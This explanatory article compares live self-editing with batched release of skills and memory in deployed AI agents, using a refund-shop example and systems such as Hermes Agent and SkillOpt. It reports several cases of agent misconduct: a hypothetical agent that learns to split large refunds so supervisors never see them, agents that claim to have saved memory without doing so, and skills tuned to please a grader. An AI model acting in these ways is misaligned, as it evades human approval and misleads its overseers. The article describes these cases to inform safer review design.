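# Live self-editing and batched releases in deployed AI agents

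## What are live self-editing and batched release?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment service, and using each result to choose the next call until the task ends. Ordinary text stored in files determines part of an agent's behaviour, so the agent can improve after deployment without any retraining of the language model. In live self-editing, or live editing, the agent rewrites those files while it works, and each change takes effect as soon as the agent writes it. In batched release, a separate process collects proposed changes, checks them together and puts them into use as one numbered version.

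### What stays fixed and what changes

The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. In December 2025, Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, described an agent as weights plus context, meaning all the text the model reads before it acts. Two copies of the same model can behave like different agents if their contexts differ. Letta named one exception to fixed weights, Cursor's code-completion model, which kept learning from its users' feedback.

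*Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) divides the changeable part further, into the harness and the context. The harness is the code that drives the agent, together with any instructions and tools that are always present. The context, in Chase's narrower sense, lies outside the harness and configures it. Most of what agents edit is in the context, as instructions, skills or memory. Instructions are standing directions for all tasks. A skill holds the procedure for one kind of task, such as issuing a refund. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) defines skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent finds and loads when it needs them. Memory holds facts and preferences saved for later sessions, such as that a customer prefers email. A self-edit is a lasting change to any of these three that an agent, rather than a person,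 wrote.

One reason to edit an agent's text instead of its weights is that the routines it needs depend on tools, interfaces and company conventions, which change faster than anyone retrains a model, according to *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026). Another is that people can read a text edit, compare it with the previous version and restore that version. Software can verify the format of a tool call in advance, but according to the survey, no current skill format lets software verify plain-language instructions before the agent follows them.

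The choice between updating at once and updating in batches is older than language models. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey, contrasts batch learning, where all the training data must be available before training starts, with online learning, where the learner updates its predictor at every step as data arrive. A weekly release is closest to what *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines as batch-incremental learning, which includes updating on one example at a time as the special case of a batch of one. *SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to agents. The textbook learner is given the right answer after each example, but the agent in *SkillAny* never is, and has to rely on another model's judgement of whether it succeeded. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent with a growing skill library, which played the video game Minecraft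 using GPT-4 without fine-tuning. The agent wrote its skills as small programs, and even this early form of live editing had an automatic check, because a program was saved only after a second GPT-4 instance had confirmed that the task was complete.

### A refund skill that breaks on Monday

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that handles ten refund requests an hour, from 9:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday. Its refund skill has three steps: find the order, check that the return period is still open, and call the refund service with the order number and amount. Over the weekend, the payments team changes the service so that every call must also include a region code, but nobody updates the skill.

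On Monday at 9:00 the first refund call fails with the message "region missing". The agent searches the order record, finds the region code next to the customer's address and repeats the call. By 9:04 the refund has gone through. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of correction within one task from improvement that carries over to later tasks. Up to this point, live self-editing and batched release work the same way.

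Under live editing, at 9:05 the agent adds an instruction to the skill: send the region code from the order record with every refund. The next customer writes at 9:06 and gets a refund on the first attempt, as does everyone after that. The waiting time between proposing an edit and using it is close to zero.

Under a Friday release, the skill stays unchanged until Friday. At 9:05 on Monday the agent files the same line as a proposal, which is stored with the trajectory of the 9:00 task (the record of the agent's actions, the tool results and the outcome). At 9:06 a new session opens the old skill and its first call fails too. That session may spend a few minutes finding the region code itself, or it may give up and pass the customer to a human colleague. By 17:00 the same failure has occurred 80 times. On Thursday evening the release process reads the week's proposals and trajectories and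 drafts a new version of the skill. On Friday morning it tests the draft on refund tasks that were not used to write it (held-out validation). At 14:00 an employee reads the change, and at 16:00 version 12 of the skill goes into use. By then, about 103 hours have passed since the proposal was filed, and 390 requests have started from the broken skill, compared with one under live editing.

A real team would probably rush out a fix for such an obvious break. The example keeps the schedule rigid to show the harm a delayed fix can do. Even then, the harm depends on how well the agent recovers within a task, which neither design determines. The shop loses a few minutes on each of 390 refunds if the agent finds the region code in every session, but its staff must process all 390 by hand if the agent never finds it.

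### The same week with a wrong lesson

The shop also requires a supervisor to approve any refund above €500. This rule is not in the skill, but the refund service enforces it by rejecting calls for larger amounts, with an error that reads only "amount not accepted". On Tuesday at 11:00 the agent tries to refund €900 and the call fails. It then tries two refunds of €450, and both go through. The agent concludes that large refunds must be split in two.

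With live editing, that sentence is in the skill by 11:05. Suppose one refund an hour exceeds €500. Each of these now goes out in two halves, and no supervisor sees it. The trajectories show no sign of a mistake, because no call fails any more; if anything, each split refund looks like further evidence for the rule. On Thursday at 15:00 a bookkeeper notices the pairs of payments. The detection time, which is how long a harmful edit stays in use before someone notices and removes it, is about 52 hours, and some twenty large refunds have gone out without a supervisor seeing them. Undo, which means restoring the version of the skill from before the edit, takes a minute but does not bring back the money.

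With a Friday release, the lesson is only a proposal until the end of the week. The €900 refund has still gone out in halves, since neither design governs what an agent improvises inside a task, and other sessions may find the same trick. The check before release may also miss the error. A held-out test that counts completed refunds will favour the bad edit, because large refunds fail with the old skill and succeed with the new one. An employee who has heard of the €500 rule will strike the line out in seconds, but one who hasn't may let it pass, and then the harm starts on Friday at 16:00 instead of Tuesday at 11:05. Waiting gives someone a chance to catch the error, but how much that helps depends on what the checker knows.

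Researchers have produced such lessons in the laboratory. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a service agent whose memory links refunds with good customer feedback, so it starts offering refunds that nobody asked for. The researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback followed by a new request, and tested seven leading models of the time on them. In more than 60% of the cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action that had scored well in the past, against the interests of the user or the company. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, this figure measures how readily a model follows a misleading record, not how often a working agent would build one up.

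### Three choices that people run together

Handling an agent's edits involves three separate choices: when an edit takes effect, who or what accepts it, and who receives it. Discussions of the subject tend to associate live editing with no review and batching with human review, but the refund example doesn't fit neatly into that pairing.

Chase describes the two usual times to update an agent's context. The agent can do it "in the hot path", as it works on the task, or an offline job can extract the changes from recent trajectories afterwards. Either way, the update normally helps only later tasks. The Monday edit, for example, did not help the 9:00 customer, whose refund had already gone through.

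Acceptance is a separate matter. An approval gate is a step at which an edit waits until a person or a program accepts it, and designers can attach one to a single edit as easily as to a batch:

- Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *EvoGuard*, have an agent rewrite its skill after every task. A separately trained model then reads the old and the new text and keeps the one it predicts to work better. No person takes part.
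- AgentClick, one of the systems in the survey by Badhe and colleagues, holds each procedure that the model has written until a human engineer approves or modifies it.
- In *FilingLoop* (2026), a study of agents that review and revise corporate disclosures, the skills stay unchanged for a batch of at most 16 tasks. An automatic editor then updates them from the results, and only tasks that have not yet started use the new version.
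- Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces "dreaming", a scheduled review of past sessions, and lets the customer decide whether the resulting memory changes apply themselves or wait for review.

| | A program accepts the edit, or nothing does | A person accepts the edit |
|---|---|---|
| One edit at a time | EvoGuard, by Wang and colleagues: a trained model keeps or rejects each rewrite | AgentClick, in the survey by Badhe and colleagues: an engineer approves or modifies the procedure |
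| Edits in a batch | *FilingLoop*: the update follows automatically after up to 16 tasks | Dreaming, by Anthropic, with review switched on |

All four combinations exist, so neither choice determines the other. Even a demanding test can run without a person. In *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents*, Shang and Yang (2026) leave the deployed agent unchanged while a second model studies its logs, proposes skills, and runs the same tasks with and without each one. Only skills that pass enter the agent's library, and the system keeps a record of the rejected ones. Some objections to live editing are therefore really about missing approval or weak evidence. Someone who minds that no human read the refund edit wants an approval gate, which a weekly batch that applies itself would not provide. If the objection is that the agent generalised from a single failed call, the problem is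 the evidence, and an approver who sees only the finished sentence may not be able to judge that.

The remaining choice is who receives the edit. Chase distinguishes learning for the whole agent from learning for one user, team or organisation, and notes that a system can mix them. The region code belongs in the skill that serves all customers, because the refund service now requires it for everyone. A customer's wish for store credit belongs in that customer's memory. If the agent had saved the splitting rule as a note about the customer with the €900 order, the damage would have been limited to that customer. Text edits can also help agents that didn't write them. Wang and colleagues gave Voyager's skill library to a different agent, AutoGPT, in a new Minecraft world. With three attempts at each of four new tasks, AutoGPT completed three of the tasks at least once, compared with none without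 the library. A bad skill can presumably spread the same way, which makes the choice of recipient more important.

### Four criteria for comparing the designs

Live self-editing is, almost by definition, faster than batched release. Three other criteria for comparing them concern what people can find out and do after something has gone wrong.

- Speed of adaptation is the time from a change in the agent's circumstances, such as the new region code, to the first task that benefits from a suitable edit.
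- Reviewability, in the sense of Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, means that records from every stage allow a meaningful review of single decisions and of the process as a whole.
- Reproducibility is the ability to reconstruct a past action from the exact model, skills, instructions, memory and inputs that the agent had at that moment.
- Accountability is a relationship in which an identifiable actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or an auditor, that can impose consequences; Cobbe and colleagues take this model from the political scientist Mark Bovens.

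In practice, these do not always occur together. With each batch, *FilingLoop* stores a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of the skill version in use, so a researcher can later tell which version produced which result. This helps with reproducibility, but the hash does not show why the skill was edited or who approved the edit. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information, or the wrong kind, can also obscure a process. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) goes further than their framework by requiring that a reviewer can understand a decision from one record made at the time, without piecing it together from several stages. For the bookkeeper on Thursday afternoon, such a record would have to show the skill text in force when each pair of payments went out, the failed €900 call that led to the edit, and who or what had accepted the edit.

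## How does an agent edit its own skills while it is in use?

Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from the company Nous Research, edits its own skills live unless its user tells it not to. It runs in a terminal or through chat services such as Slack and Telegram, using a local or remote model. Its skills are text files in one folder. Some come with the program (bundled skills). The user can install others from an online catalogue called the Skills Hub, and the agent can write its own. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent can modify or delete any of them. Suppose the shop's support agent runs on Hermes and, again at 9:04 on Monday, has just worked out that refunds now need a region code.

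### What prompts an edit

The trigger is a written instruction in the system prompt, a set of standing directions that the model reads at the start of every session. In Hermes, the instruction is to record any non-trivial procedure for reuse. According to Nous Research, the agent saves something when it has worked out a series of steps worth repeating, found a working approach after errors, or been corrected by the user. The 9:00 refund fits that description because a call failed and the retry succeeded. The model itself decides what to save. Use Apify's *Hermes Learning Loop* (2026), a guide whose publisher checked it against the official documentation in September, reports no confidence score or similarity threshold anywhere in the process.

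Hermes Agent must also judge that it completed the task successfully before it creates a skill, according to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, an article that compares it with a rival personal agent. The region code meets this condition, but so does Tuesday's €900 refund, which the agent also counts as a success once both halves have gone through.

In CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, a tester gave Hermes a program for training a small prediction model that crashed on numbers with commas, text categories and missing values. The prompt told the agent to debug the program and did not mention skills. Running on a local model with 30 billion parameters, the agent got the program working in 14 tool calls and then saved a skill called "data-cleaning-for-machine-learning". This single run shows that an agent can do this, but not how often it happens. The skill is fairly generic,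 with instructions to inspect the data types, convert text to numbers and handle missing values. The original program also measured accuracy on the same rows it had trained on, which tends to overstate accuracy, and the extract of the skill that CodeCut prints doesn't warn about this. The agent reported the accuracy figure the prompt asked for, a perfect 1.0, and the task counted as done.

If the agent saves nothing during a task, it may still do so afterwards. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* describes a background review in which Hermes starts a copy of the agent after a turn (one user message and all the work that answers it). The copy rereads the conversation and decides whether to save a memory or change a skill. By default it runs on the same model as the conversation and can use only the tools for memory, skills and reading files, so it could not accidentally send another refund.

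Nous Research's *Curator*, an undated page, gives the interval between reviews as about ten agent turns. James' Growth Diary, in *What the Agent Does While Idle*, quotes source code with more exact intervals, ten user turns for a memory review and ten tool calls for a skill review. A refund that takes four calls doesn't trigger a skill review on its own. If the agent fails to save the region code at 9:05, the review may well miss it too.

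When the model runs at an online provider, the review finishes within seconds. On Hermes's own local model server, the review would compete with the user's next request, so Hermes delays it until the machine is idle, normally by half an hour at most. If the program closes first, Hermes drops the review. After an edit, Hermes shows a short notice in the chat that the agent has changed a skill or a memory. Users can turn off the notice, but this doesn't stop the edits.

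### How the agent writes the change

The agent makes the change with a tool called skill_manage. Its "create" action writes a new skill and "delete" removes one. With "patch", the agent supplies the old wording and the new wording, and Hermes replaces one with the other. For the refund skill, the old wording is "call the refund service with the order number and amount", and the new wording adds "and the region code from the order record". The agent can also use "patch" to replace the whole document. Separate actions add or remove supporting files such as scripts.

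Nous Research wants skills to hold "lessons, not logs". A skill should state the rule and a brief reason, without the incident, the date or the conversation behind it. This keeps the skill short, since the agent has to read all of it in later sessions, but it also removes the evidence for the rule. Someone who opens the refund skill months later will see the region rule and the splitting rule stated with equal confidence, with nothing to show that the splitting rule is based on a single refund. An automatic check warns the agent when a skill grows too long or starts to read like an incident log, but it never blocks the write.

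Nothing changes unless the model calls the tool. According to Nous Research, small local models, roughly those below 30 billion parameters, often tell the user they have saved something to memory without making the call. The user finds out in the next session that nothing was saved.

### Which session first reads the new text

A session starts with only the names and short descriptions of the skills, about 3,000 tokens (word fragments). When a skill matches the task, the agent opens the full text with the skill_view tool, and that text stays in context until the session ends. The customer who writes at 9:06 starts a new session, in which the agent opens the refund skill and gets the region code. A session that opened the skill at 9:03 still has the old steps in its context, and the agent would have to open the file again to get the new ones.

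Other kinds of text reach the model at other moments:

| What the agent changed | When a session first reads the new version |
|---|---|
| The text of a skill that sessions open as needed | The next time any session opens it |
| The list of skills, after a creation or deletion | At the next turn, as a short note, even in sessions already running |
| A skill that the user has set to load in every session | When the next session starts |
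| Memory | When the next session starts, or when a running session rebuilds its system prompt |

The delays save money because model providers can reuse their earlier processing of a prompt as long as its beginning stays the same. Hermes therefore avoids changing the system prompt in the middle of a session, as Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly* explains. A chat on Telegram or Discord counts as one continuous session and can run for weeks, so a preference that the agent saves to memory on the first day may stay out of the prompt until the user starts a new session or Hermes condenses the conversation to free up space.

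An edit can also affect other agents. Some teams keep skills in a shared folder that several agents read. If Hermes has permission to write to that folder, its agent can change those skills for everyone who uses them. Nous Research advises users who want to prevent this to set file permissions.

### What changes when a person must approve

By default, the setting skills.write_approval is off, so the agent writes skills without approval, both during a task and in the background review. A separate scanner for dangerous content, such as instructions to steal passwords, is also off by default. Nous Research says legitimate work with login keys triggered it too often. The company suggests turning approval on for secure environments, for small models that misjudge what they have learned, or for anyone who wants to see what the agent teaches itself.

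When approval is on, Hermes stages every skill edit, including deletions, and leaves the skill unchanged until the user approves the edit. The user sees a one-line summary of each waiting edit, can open a diff (a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text), and can approve or reject edits one at a time or all at once. Waiting edits survive a restart. In chat apps, Hermes shortens long diffs, and the user can approve an edit from its summary without opening the diff. A supervisor who saw only "patch refund skill" on Tuesday could easily approve the splitting rule without noticing it.

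On Monday, the region code would wait from 9:05 until somebody checked it. If a supervisor checks at 9:30, about four more requests start from the broken skill. If the supervisor checks only on Friday afternoon, the shop has most of the delay of a weekly release without its other parts, because Nous Research describes no step that tests the waiting edits together on sample tasks and no common version number for the result.

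Memory has its own approval setting, also off by default. When it is on, Hermes asks the user immediately in the terminal, since memory entries are short enough to read in full, and stages them elsewhere. When it is off, Hermes writes to memory freely, except that the background review still stages its changes to existing entries and its removals of them, according to Nous Research. If an entry has changed by the time the user approves a staged edit, Hermes refuses to apply it, so an approval cannot alter text the user never saw.

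### How Hermes clears out old skills

An agent that creates skills freely soon has too many of them, some nearly identical. Hermes therefore includes a clean-up process called the curator. It runs when at least seven days have passed since its last run and the agent has been idle for two hours. Normally it only marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archives it after 30 days. The user can restore archived skills.

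Those numbers come from the configuration block in *Curator*. A later passage on the same page and the status display in CodeCut's test both give 30 and 90 days, so the longer periods may be left over from an earlier version. The page also contradicts itself about pinned skills, which are those the user has marked for protection. According to its introduction, skill_manage cannot be used on them, but according to its detailed section, pinning blocks only deletion and the agent can still patch them. If the detailed section is correct, a shop that pins its refund skill to keep the wording fixed would not stop the agent from changing it.

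The curator manages only skills that carry a certain marker, which the background review adds to the skills it creates. Skills that the agent creates during a conversation don't get the marker, because Nous Research treats them as something the user wanted. They stay in the folder, and the curator doesn't manage them unless the user hands them over. The data-cleaning skill in CodeCut's test looks like one of these, although nobody had asked for it. In Nous Research's example status report, the curator manages 43 skills and leaves 112 alone.

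Pruning by disuse also doesn't remove skills that are wrong but often used. The agent opens the skill containing the splitting rule ten times an hour, so the curator would never archive it.

The curator can also have a model merge overlapping skills. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent v0.12.0 (v2026.4.30)* (2026), the April release notes that introduced the curator, listed merging as part of its ordinary work, along with grading and pruning. By June, Nous Research's *Hermes Agent v0.17.0 (v2026.6.19)* (2026) announced that routine runs no longer spent money on a model. Merging is now off by default because of its cost, typically 50 to 100 model calls for a full pass, and because it makes broad changes to the library. CodeCut tried it in preview mode on three test skills about cleaning data files, and the curator proposed merging all three into the data-cleaning skill. This was an easy case because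 the tester had written all three to describe the same workflow. Before a real merge, Hermes saves a copy of the active skill library so that the user can undo the whole run.

### The record of edits, and undo

Hermes records each change to a skill in a log called the ledger. Each entry shows whether the change came from the agent during a task, the curator (a label that also covers the background review), or the user. It also records the action (such as "patch" or "delete"), a hash of every affected file before and after, and the session that led to the change, if available. Hermes also keeps the file contents, so a user can reverse a single edit with one command. On Thursday at 15:00, someone at the shop could look up Tuesday's 11:05 patch and restore the refund skill to the version before it.

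Later edits to the same file complicate reversing a patch. If the agent had added a useful line on Wednesday, reversing Tuesday's patch would presumably remove that line too, and someone would have to put it back. Hermes at least records the current state before it undoes anything, and it changes nothing if it can't record that state.

If Hermes fails to write the ledger entry for an edit, the edit still goes through. Nous Research calls the ledger "telemetry, never a gate". Users can also switch the ledger off. When the file grows past about 5 megabytes, Hermes compacts it and, if that isn't enough, drops the oldest entries. A skill may therefore have been edited even if the ledger has no entry for the change. The fields that Nous Research lists also don't include an approver, so even a complete ledger may not show which supervisor approved a staged edit.

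### Why an edited skill stops receiving updates

A live edit to a skill blocks later updates from Nous Research or the skill's publisher on the Skills Hub. When Hermes installs a bundled skill, it records a hash of the contents, and at each update it hashes the local copy again. If the hashes match, Hermes installs the new version. If they differ, it treats the skill as locally modified and skips it in that update and all later ones. Skills from the Hub follow much the same rule.

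The rule makes sense for people who don't want to lose changes they made to a skill by hand. But the agent's edits change the hash too, and the background review can edit bundled and installed skills without the user's approval.

Suppose the shop had installed its refund skill from the Hub. On Monday the agent adds the region code. Two weeks later the publisher releases a version that includes the region code and also sends every refund above €500 to a supervisor. When the shop updates its skills, the update skips this one because the agent added a line to it. The shop got its fix four days before a Friday release would have delivered it, but it misses every later version of the skill until someone intervenes.

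A user who steps in has to choose between the two texts. For a bundled skill, the user can restore the current official version, which deletes the local edits, or have Hermes treat the edited text as the new baseline, which the next official change should then overwrite. For a Hub skill, a forced update replaces the edited copy. Nous Research describes no command that merges the agent's edits into the publisher's new text, so a user who wants both has to combine them manually.

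When a developer changes the standard system prompt or tool descriptions that Nous Research ships, an automatic test fails until the proposal includes the complete new text. Nous Research says that reviewers then read the differences and the core team must approve them before the change goes in. This review covers the instruction that tells the agent to save skills, but not the skills that agents then write on users' machines.

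## How does a system collect improvements and ship them as a release?

In a batched release, unlike in Hermes by default, an agent's proposals must pass several checks before any session uses them. For the refund skill, the path from Monday's failed call to version 12 has seven stages:

1. Log trajectories from every session, whether or not the task went well.
2. Find recurring failures. The release process groups the week's records, and hundreds of them contain the message "region missing".
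3. Write candidate edits. A model or a person drafts the line about the region code, together with any other fixes the records suggest.
4. Test the candidate by held-out validation.
5. Review the difference. Someone reads the diff, along with the test result.
6. Release a numbered version, so that anyone can later tell which text a session used.
7. Watch the new version, in case the old failure persists or a new one appears.

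Some systems skip one or more of these stages. SkillOpt, a program that Microsoft developed with three Chinese universities, covers the first four in detail.

### How SkillOpt writes and tests an edit

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) treats a skill file much as engineers treat a model's weights during training. The method makes a small change to the file, measures the result and keeps the change if the score rises. The target model carries out the tasks, and an optimizer model reads its trajectories and edits the skill.

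In Microsoft's *SkillOpt* project, every task needs an automatic score between 0 and 1. The researchers divide the tasks into three sets. Training tasks supply experience, selection tasks decide whether an edit stays, and test tasks measure the finished skill. For SearchQA, a benchmark of questions with accompanying text, the project's code repository lists 400 training, 200 selection and 1,400 test tasks.

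SkillOpt first scores the starting skill on the selection tasks. It then makes four passes, called epochs, through the training tasks, and by default repeats these steps within each:

1. The target model attempts 40 training tasks with the current skill. SkillOpt records the messages, tool calls, outputs and scores.
2. The optimizer separates failures from successes and reads them in groups of eight. It proposes corrections from the failures and notes habits worth keeping from the successes. Its prompt asks for patterns common to the group and forbids values that fit only one task.
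3. The optimizer merges the proposals, gives corrections priority and ranks the result. It keeps at most four edits, a limit that falls to two as the run goes on. Each edit adds, replaces or deletes a passage.
4. SkillOpt applies these edits together to make one candidate skill, and the target model attempts the selection tasks with it.
5. If the candidate's average score is strictly higher than the current skill's, the candidate replaces it. SkillOpt rejects ties.
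6. When SkillOpt rejects a candidate, it stores the edits and the change in score in a buffer. The optimizer reads this buffer before its next proposals, so that it doesn't try the same thing again. The buffer empties at the start of each epoch.

Write $r(x, s)$ for the score on task $x$ with skill $s$, and $D_{\text{sel}}$ for the set of selection tasks. SkillOpt accepts the candidate $s'$ in place of $s$ only if

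$$\frac{1}{|D_{\text{sel}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{sel}}} r(x, s') \;>\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{sel}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{sel}}} r(x, s).$$

SkillOpt accepts or rejects a candidate based only on its average score across the selection tasks. With 200 tasks, one more correct answer is enough for acceptance, even if it was luck. Because SkillOpt tests several edits as one candidate, it can accept a harmful edit along with three useful ones, or reject a useful edit because the others lower the score.

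Each of these steps responds to the latest 40 tasks, so a later edit may undo what an earlier one achieved. From the second epoch on, SkillOpt therefore adds a slow update. The target model attempts the same 20 training tasks twice, once with the skill from the end of the previous epoch and once with the current one. The optimizer sees which tasks improved, got worse or stayed the same, and writes guidance into a block of the skill that ordinary edits can't change. In the paper, this guidance must pass the selection test too. The optimizer also keeps notes on which kinds of edit have helped, but the target model never sees them. At the end, SkillOpt exports the skill with the best selection score and runs it on the test tasks.

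In June 2026, according to Microsoft's *SkillOpt Documentation & Reproduction Guide*, the released program by default added the slow guidance to both the current skill and the best skill so far without testing it. The exported file could therefore contain instructions that had never passed the selection test. To use the paper's method, users had to change a setting.

### How much SkillOpt gained, and over what

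Yang and colleagues tested SkillOpt with seven models on six benchmarks. They also tested it with one of those models, GPT-5.5, on five of the benchmarks inside two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. SkillOpt came first or tied for first in all 52 combinations. The table gives the test scores, in percent, for GPT-5.5 outside the coding agents. "Best rival" is the highest score achieved by a skill written by a person, a skill that a model wrote in one attempt, or any of three other automatic methods.

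| Benchmark | No skill | Skill written by a person | Best rival | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (questions with accompanying text) | 77.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 87.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 41.8 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| OfficeQA (questions about office documents) | 33.1 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| DocVQA (questions about scanned pages) | 78.8 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 91.2 |
| LiveMathematicianBench (multiple-choice mathematics) | 37.6 | 38.4 | 52.0 | 66.9 |
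| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 83.6 | 91.8 | 93.3 | 95.5 |
| Average | 58.8 | 73.7 | 76.9 | 82.3 |

SkillOpt's headline gain of 23.5 points is measured against using no skill. A skill written by a person already provides about 15 of those points. SkillOpt adds the other 8.6, and more than half of that comes from the mathematics benchmark.

Three of the SkillOpt scores also seem to come from tuning. The scores for SearchQA, SpreadsheetBench and LiveMathematicianBench exactly match results in the paper's own experiments with non-default settings. With the default settings, SkillOpt scored 87.1, 77.5 and 61.3, which still beats the best rival on all three, but by a smaller margin.

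The results make a good case for testing skills before release, because some plausible skills made the models perform much worse. The skill that a model wrote in one attempt lowered GPT-5.4's score on OfficeQA from 50.0 to 20.4. On ALFWorld, the skill written by a person lowered the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's score from 73.1 to 56.7.

It is harder to say how much the selection test itself contributes, because Yang and colleagues report no run of SkillOpt with the test switched off. They did remove other parts one at a time. Without the buffer of rejected edits, scores fell by 1.6 to 4.6 points on three benchmarks. Without the slow update and the optimizer's notes, the score on SpreadsheetBench fell from 77.5 to 55.0, while scores on the other two benchmarks fell by less than two points. The closest comparison for the selection test is with Trace2Skill, a rival method that draws lessons from trajectories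 and has no such test. SkillOpt beat or tied Trace2Skill wherever both ran, but the two methods differ in several other ways.

The test was strict. At the default settings, four epochs of 400 SearchQA tasks in batches of 40 produce 40 candidate updates, and four updates passed in the run that Yang and colleagues analysed. Between one and four passed in runs on the other benchmarks. The finished skills were under 2,000 tokens long, short enough to read in a few minutes. Writing them took between 21 million and 214 million tokens per benchmark.

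The method works better with a stronger optimizer but doesn't depend on one. When two smaller models edited their own skills, they achieved 56 to 74% of the gain they got with GPT-5.5 as the editor. Skills also carried over between agents. A spreadsheet skill that SkillOpt developed in Codex raised Claude Code's score from 22.1 to 81.8, slightly more than a skill developed in Claude Code itself did. A company with several agents could therefore use one release for more than one of them.

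The finished spreadsheet skill tells the agent to write calculated values into the cells even if the user's request mentions formulas, because the grader reads values. This rule raises the benchmark score, but a user who wanted a total that updates when the figures change would get a fixed number instead. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more useful skill. The refund shop's splitting rule could pass a test in much the same way.

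### Testing on a user's own past sessions

A working agent usually lacks the repeatable tasks and reference answers that a benchmark provides. SkillOpt-Sleep, a companion tool that Microsoft previewed on 15 June 2026, tries to build both from a user's past sessions with a coding agent. Its skill file, *skillopt-sleep*, describes a cycle that can run every night.

The tool reads the last 72 hours of sessions without changing them and extracts up to 40 recurring tasks, with checkable answers where it can find them. It runs the tasks again with the current skill and memory and proposes at most four edits based on the failures. It accepts them only if they produce a strict gain on tasks it has held back. The evidence is weak because there are so few tasks, and Microsoft warns that a gain in one run doesn't guarantee a broader improvement.

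Edits that pass the test go into a staging folder named after the time of the run, inside the user's project. The folder contains the complete proposed text of the skill file, the project's memory file, or both. It also contains two versions of the report, one for people and one for programs, along with a manifest of the live files the tool should replace and a diagnostics file. If no edit passes, the user still gets a report but no proposed replacement.

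At this point, nothing the agent uses has changed. The user should see the exact edits and the scores before and after them, then decides whether to adopt the proposal. If the user adopts it, the tool backs up the live files and copies the staged ones over them. For the refund shop, this would be the Friday afternoon step. The staging folder would take the place of the employee's printout, and the backup would let the shop return to version 11.

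The user can change these checks with three settings, all off by default. One adopts, without asking the user, any proposal that passes the test. Another turns the test off and accepts every edit. The third makes the test stricter by rejecting a candidate if any single held-back task gets worse. Without it, a new skill can pass even if it fails at something the old one could do, as long as the average rises.

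The test is also only as good as the judge that scores it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes an experiment with the tool's consolidation routine, which writes and tests the edits. For one group of tasks, the researchers had the judge reward completion of a harmful objective, so an edit that made the agent better at causing harm could pass and become the new skill.

### Learning from records that nobody can replay

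Rerunning old tasks is often impossible outside programming. The shop can't repeat last week's refunds on the live service without refunding customers twice, and many companies have no test copy of their software. *TeleTune* (Chen, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rerun with a prediction exercise.

TeleTune starts with telemetry, here logs of what people saw on screen and what they clicked or typed. These logs rarely record what the person was trying to do, so a model first infers a goal for each one. TeleTune then goes through the log step by step, and at each step a model predicts the next action from the goal, the earlier actions and the current skill library. If the prediction is wrong, TeleTune adds the person's real action to the history so that the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. The score for a log is the share of actions the model predicts correctly, excluding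 those that can't be predicted from the recorded context.

From there the method resembles SkillOpt's. An optimizer looks at the first wrong prediction in each log in a batch and proposes edits. TeleTune keeps the edits only if they raise the average prediction score on held-out logs. It edits general procedures first, then short rules for single decisions.

Chen and colleagues tested the result on new tasks in working software. On WorkArena, a set of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow, agents with TeleTune completed 77.1% of tasks, compared with 70.4% for the best alternative. On live websites, they completed 80.6%, compared with 72.9%. Part of the gain comes from examples that the full system selects from the logs and shows to the agent. When the examples were chosen at random instead, adding the skill library still raised success on the simpler WorkArena tasks from 65.1%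 to 83.7%. With Mistral-Medium-3.5 as the agent, however, TeleTune did no better overall than the strongest alternative.

In one run on the simpler WorkArena tasks, the researchers tested four successive versions of the library live. The versions that predicted clicks better also finished more tasks, with the success rate rising from 74.1% to 92.3%. This is encouraging, but four versions from a single run don't establish much. The training logs were also tidier than ordinary office records would be, since scripted solutions produced the WorkArena logs and paid or recruited annotators produced the website logs. However, TeleTune kept most of its lead when the researchers mixed several tasks into each WorkArena log.

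Testing edits on fixed logs also takes fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues estimate that testing the same edits in live software would have taken 5 to 75 times as many.

At the refund shop, this method would score the two lessons quite differently from a test that counts completed refunds. If the staff's logs show large refunds going to a supervisor, the splitting rule predicts the wrong action and scores badly. But the correct new line would also score badly until enough recent logs had come in, because logs from before the weekend contain no region codes. A method that scores agreement with past behaviour has this delay when the rules change.

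### Anthropic's dreams

Memory needs different upkeep from skills. An agent that saves facts after each session ends up with duplicates and contradictions, such as a note that a customer prefers email and a later one that she prefers the phone. Anthropic announced a feature called dreaming to address this on 6 May 2026, as part of Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. It was still a research preview in the November documentation.

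According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a developer starts a dream by providing an existing memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions. A Claude model reads them, merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest value and adds patterns it finds across the sessions. This takes minutes to hours. The developer can tell the model what to focus on but can't specify edits to particular lines.

A dream writes its result to a separate memory store and never changes the original. After inspecting the new store, the developer attaches it to future sessions or discards it. Even a failed or cancelled dream leaves its partial output for inspection, and the developer can read a transcript of what the model did while dreaming. Microsoft says it based SkillOpt-Sleep partly on dreams, and the system's staging folder also keeps proposals separate from the files in use.

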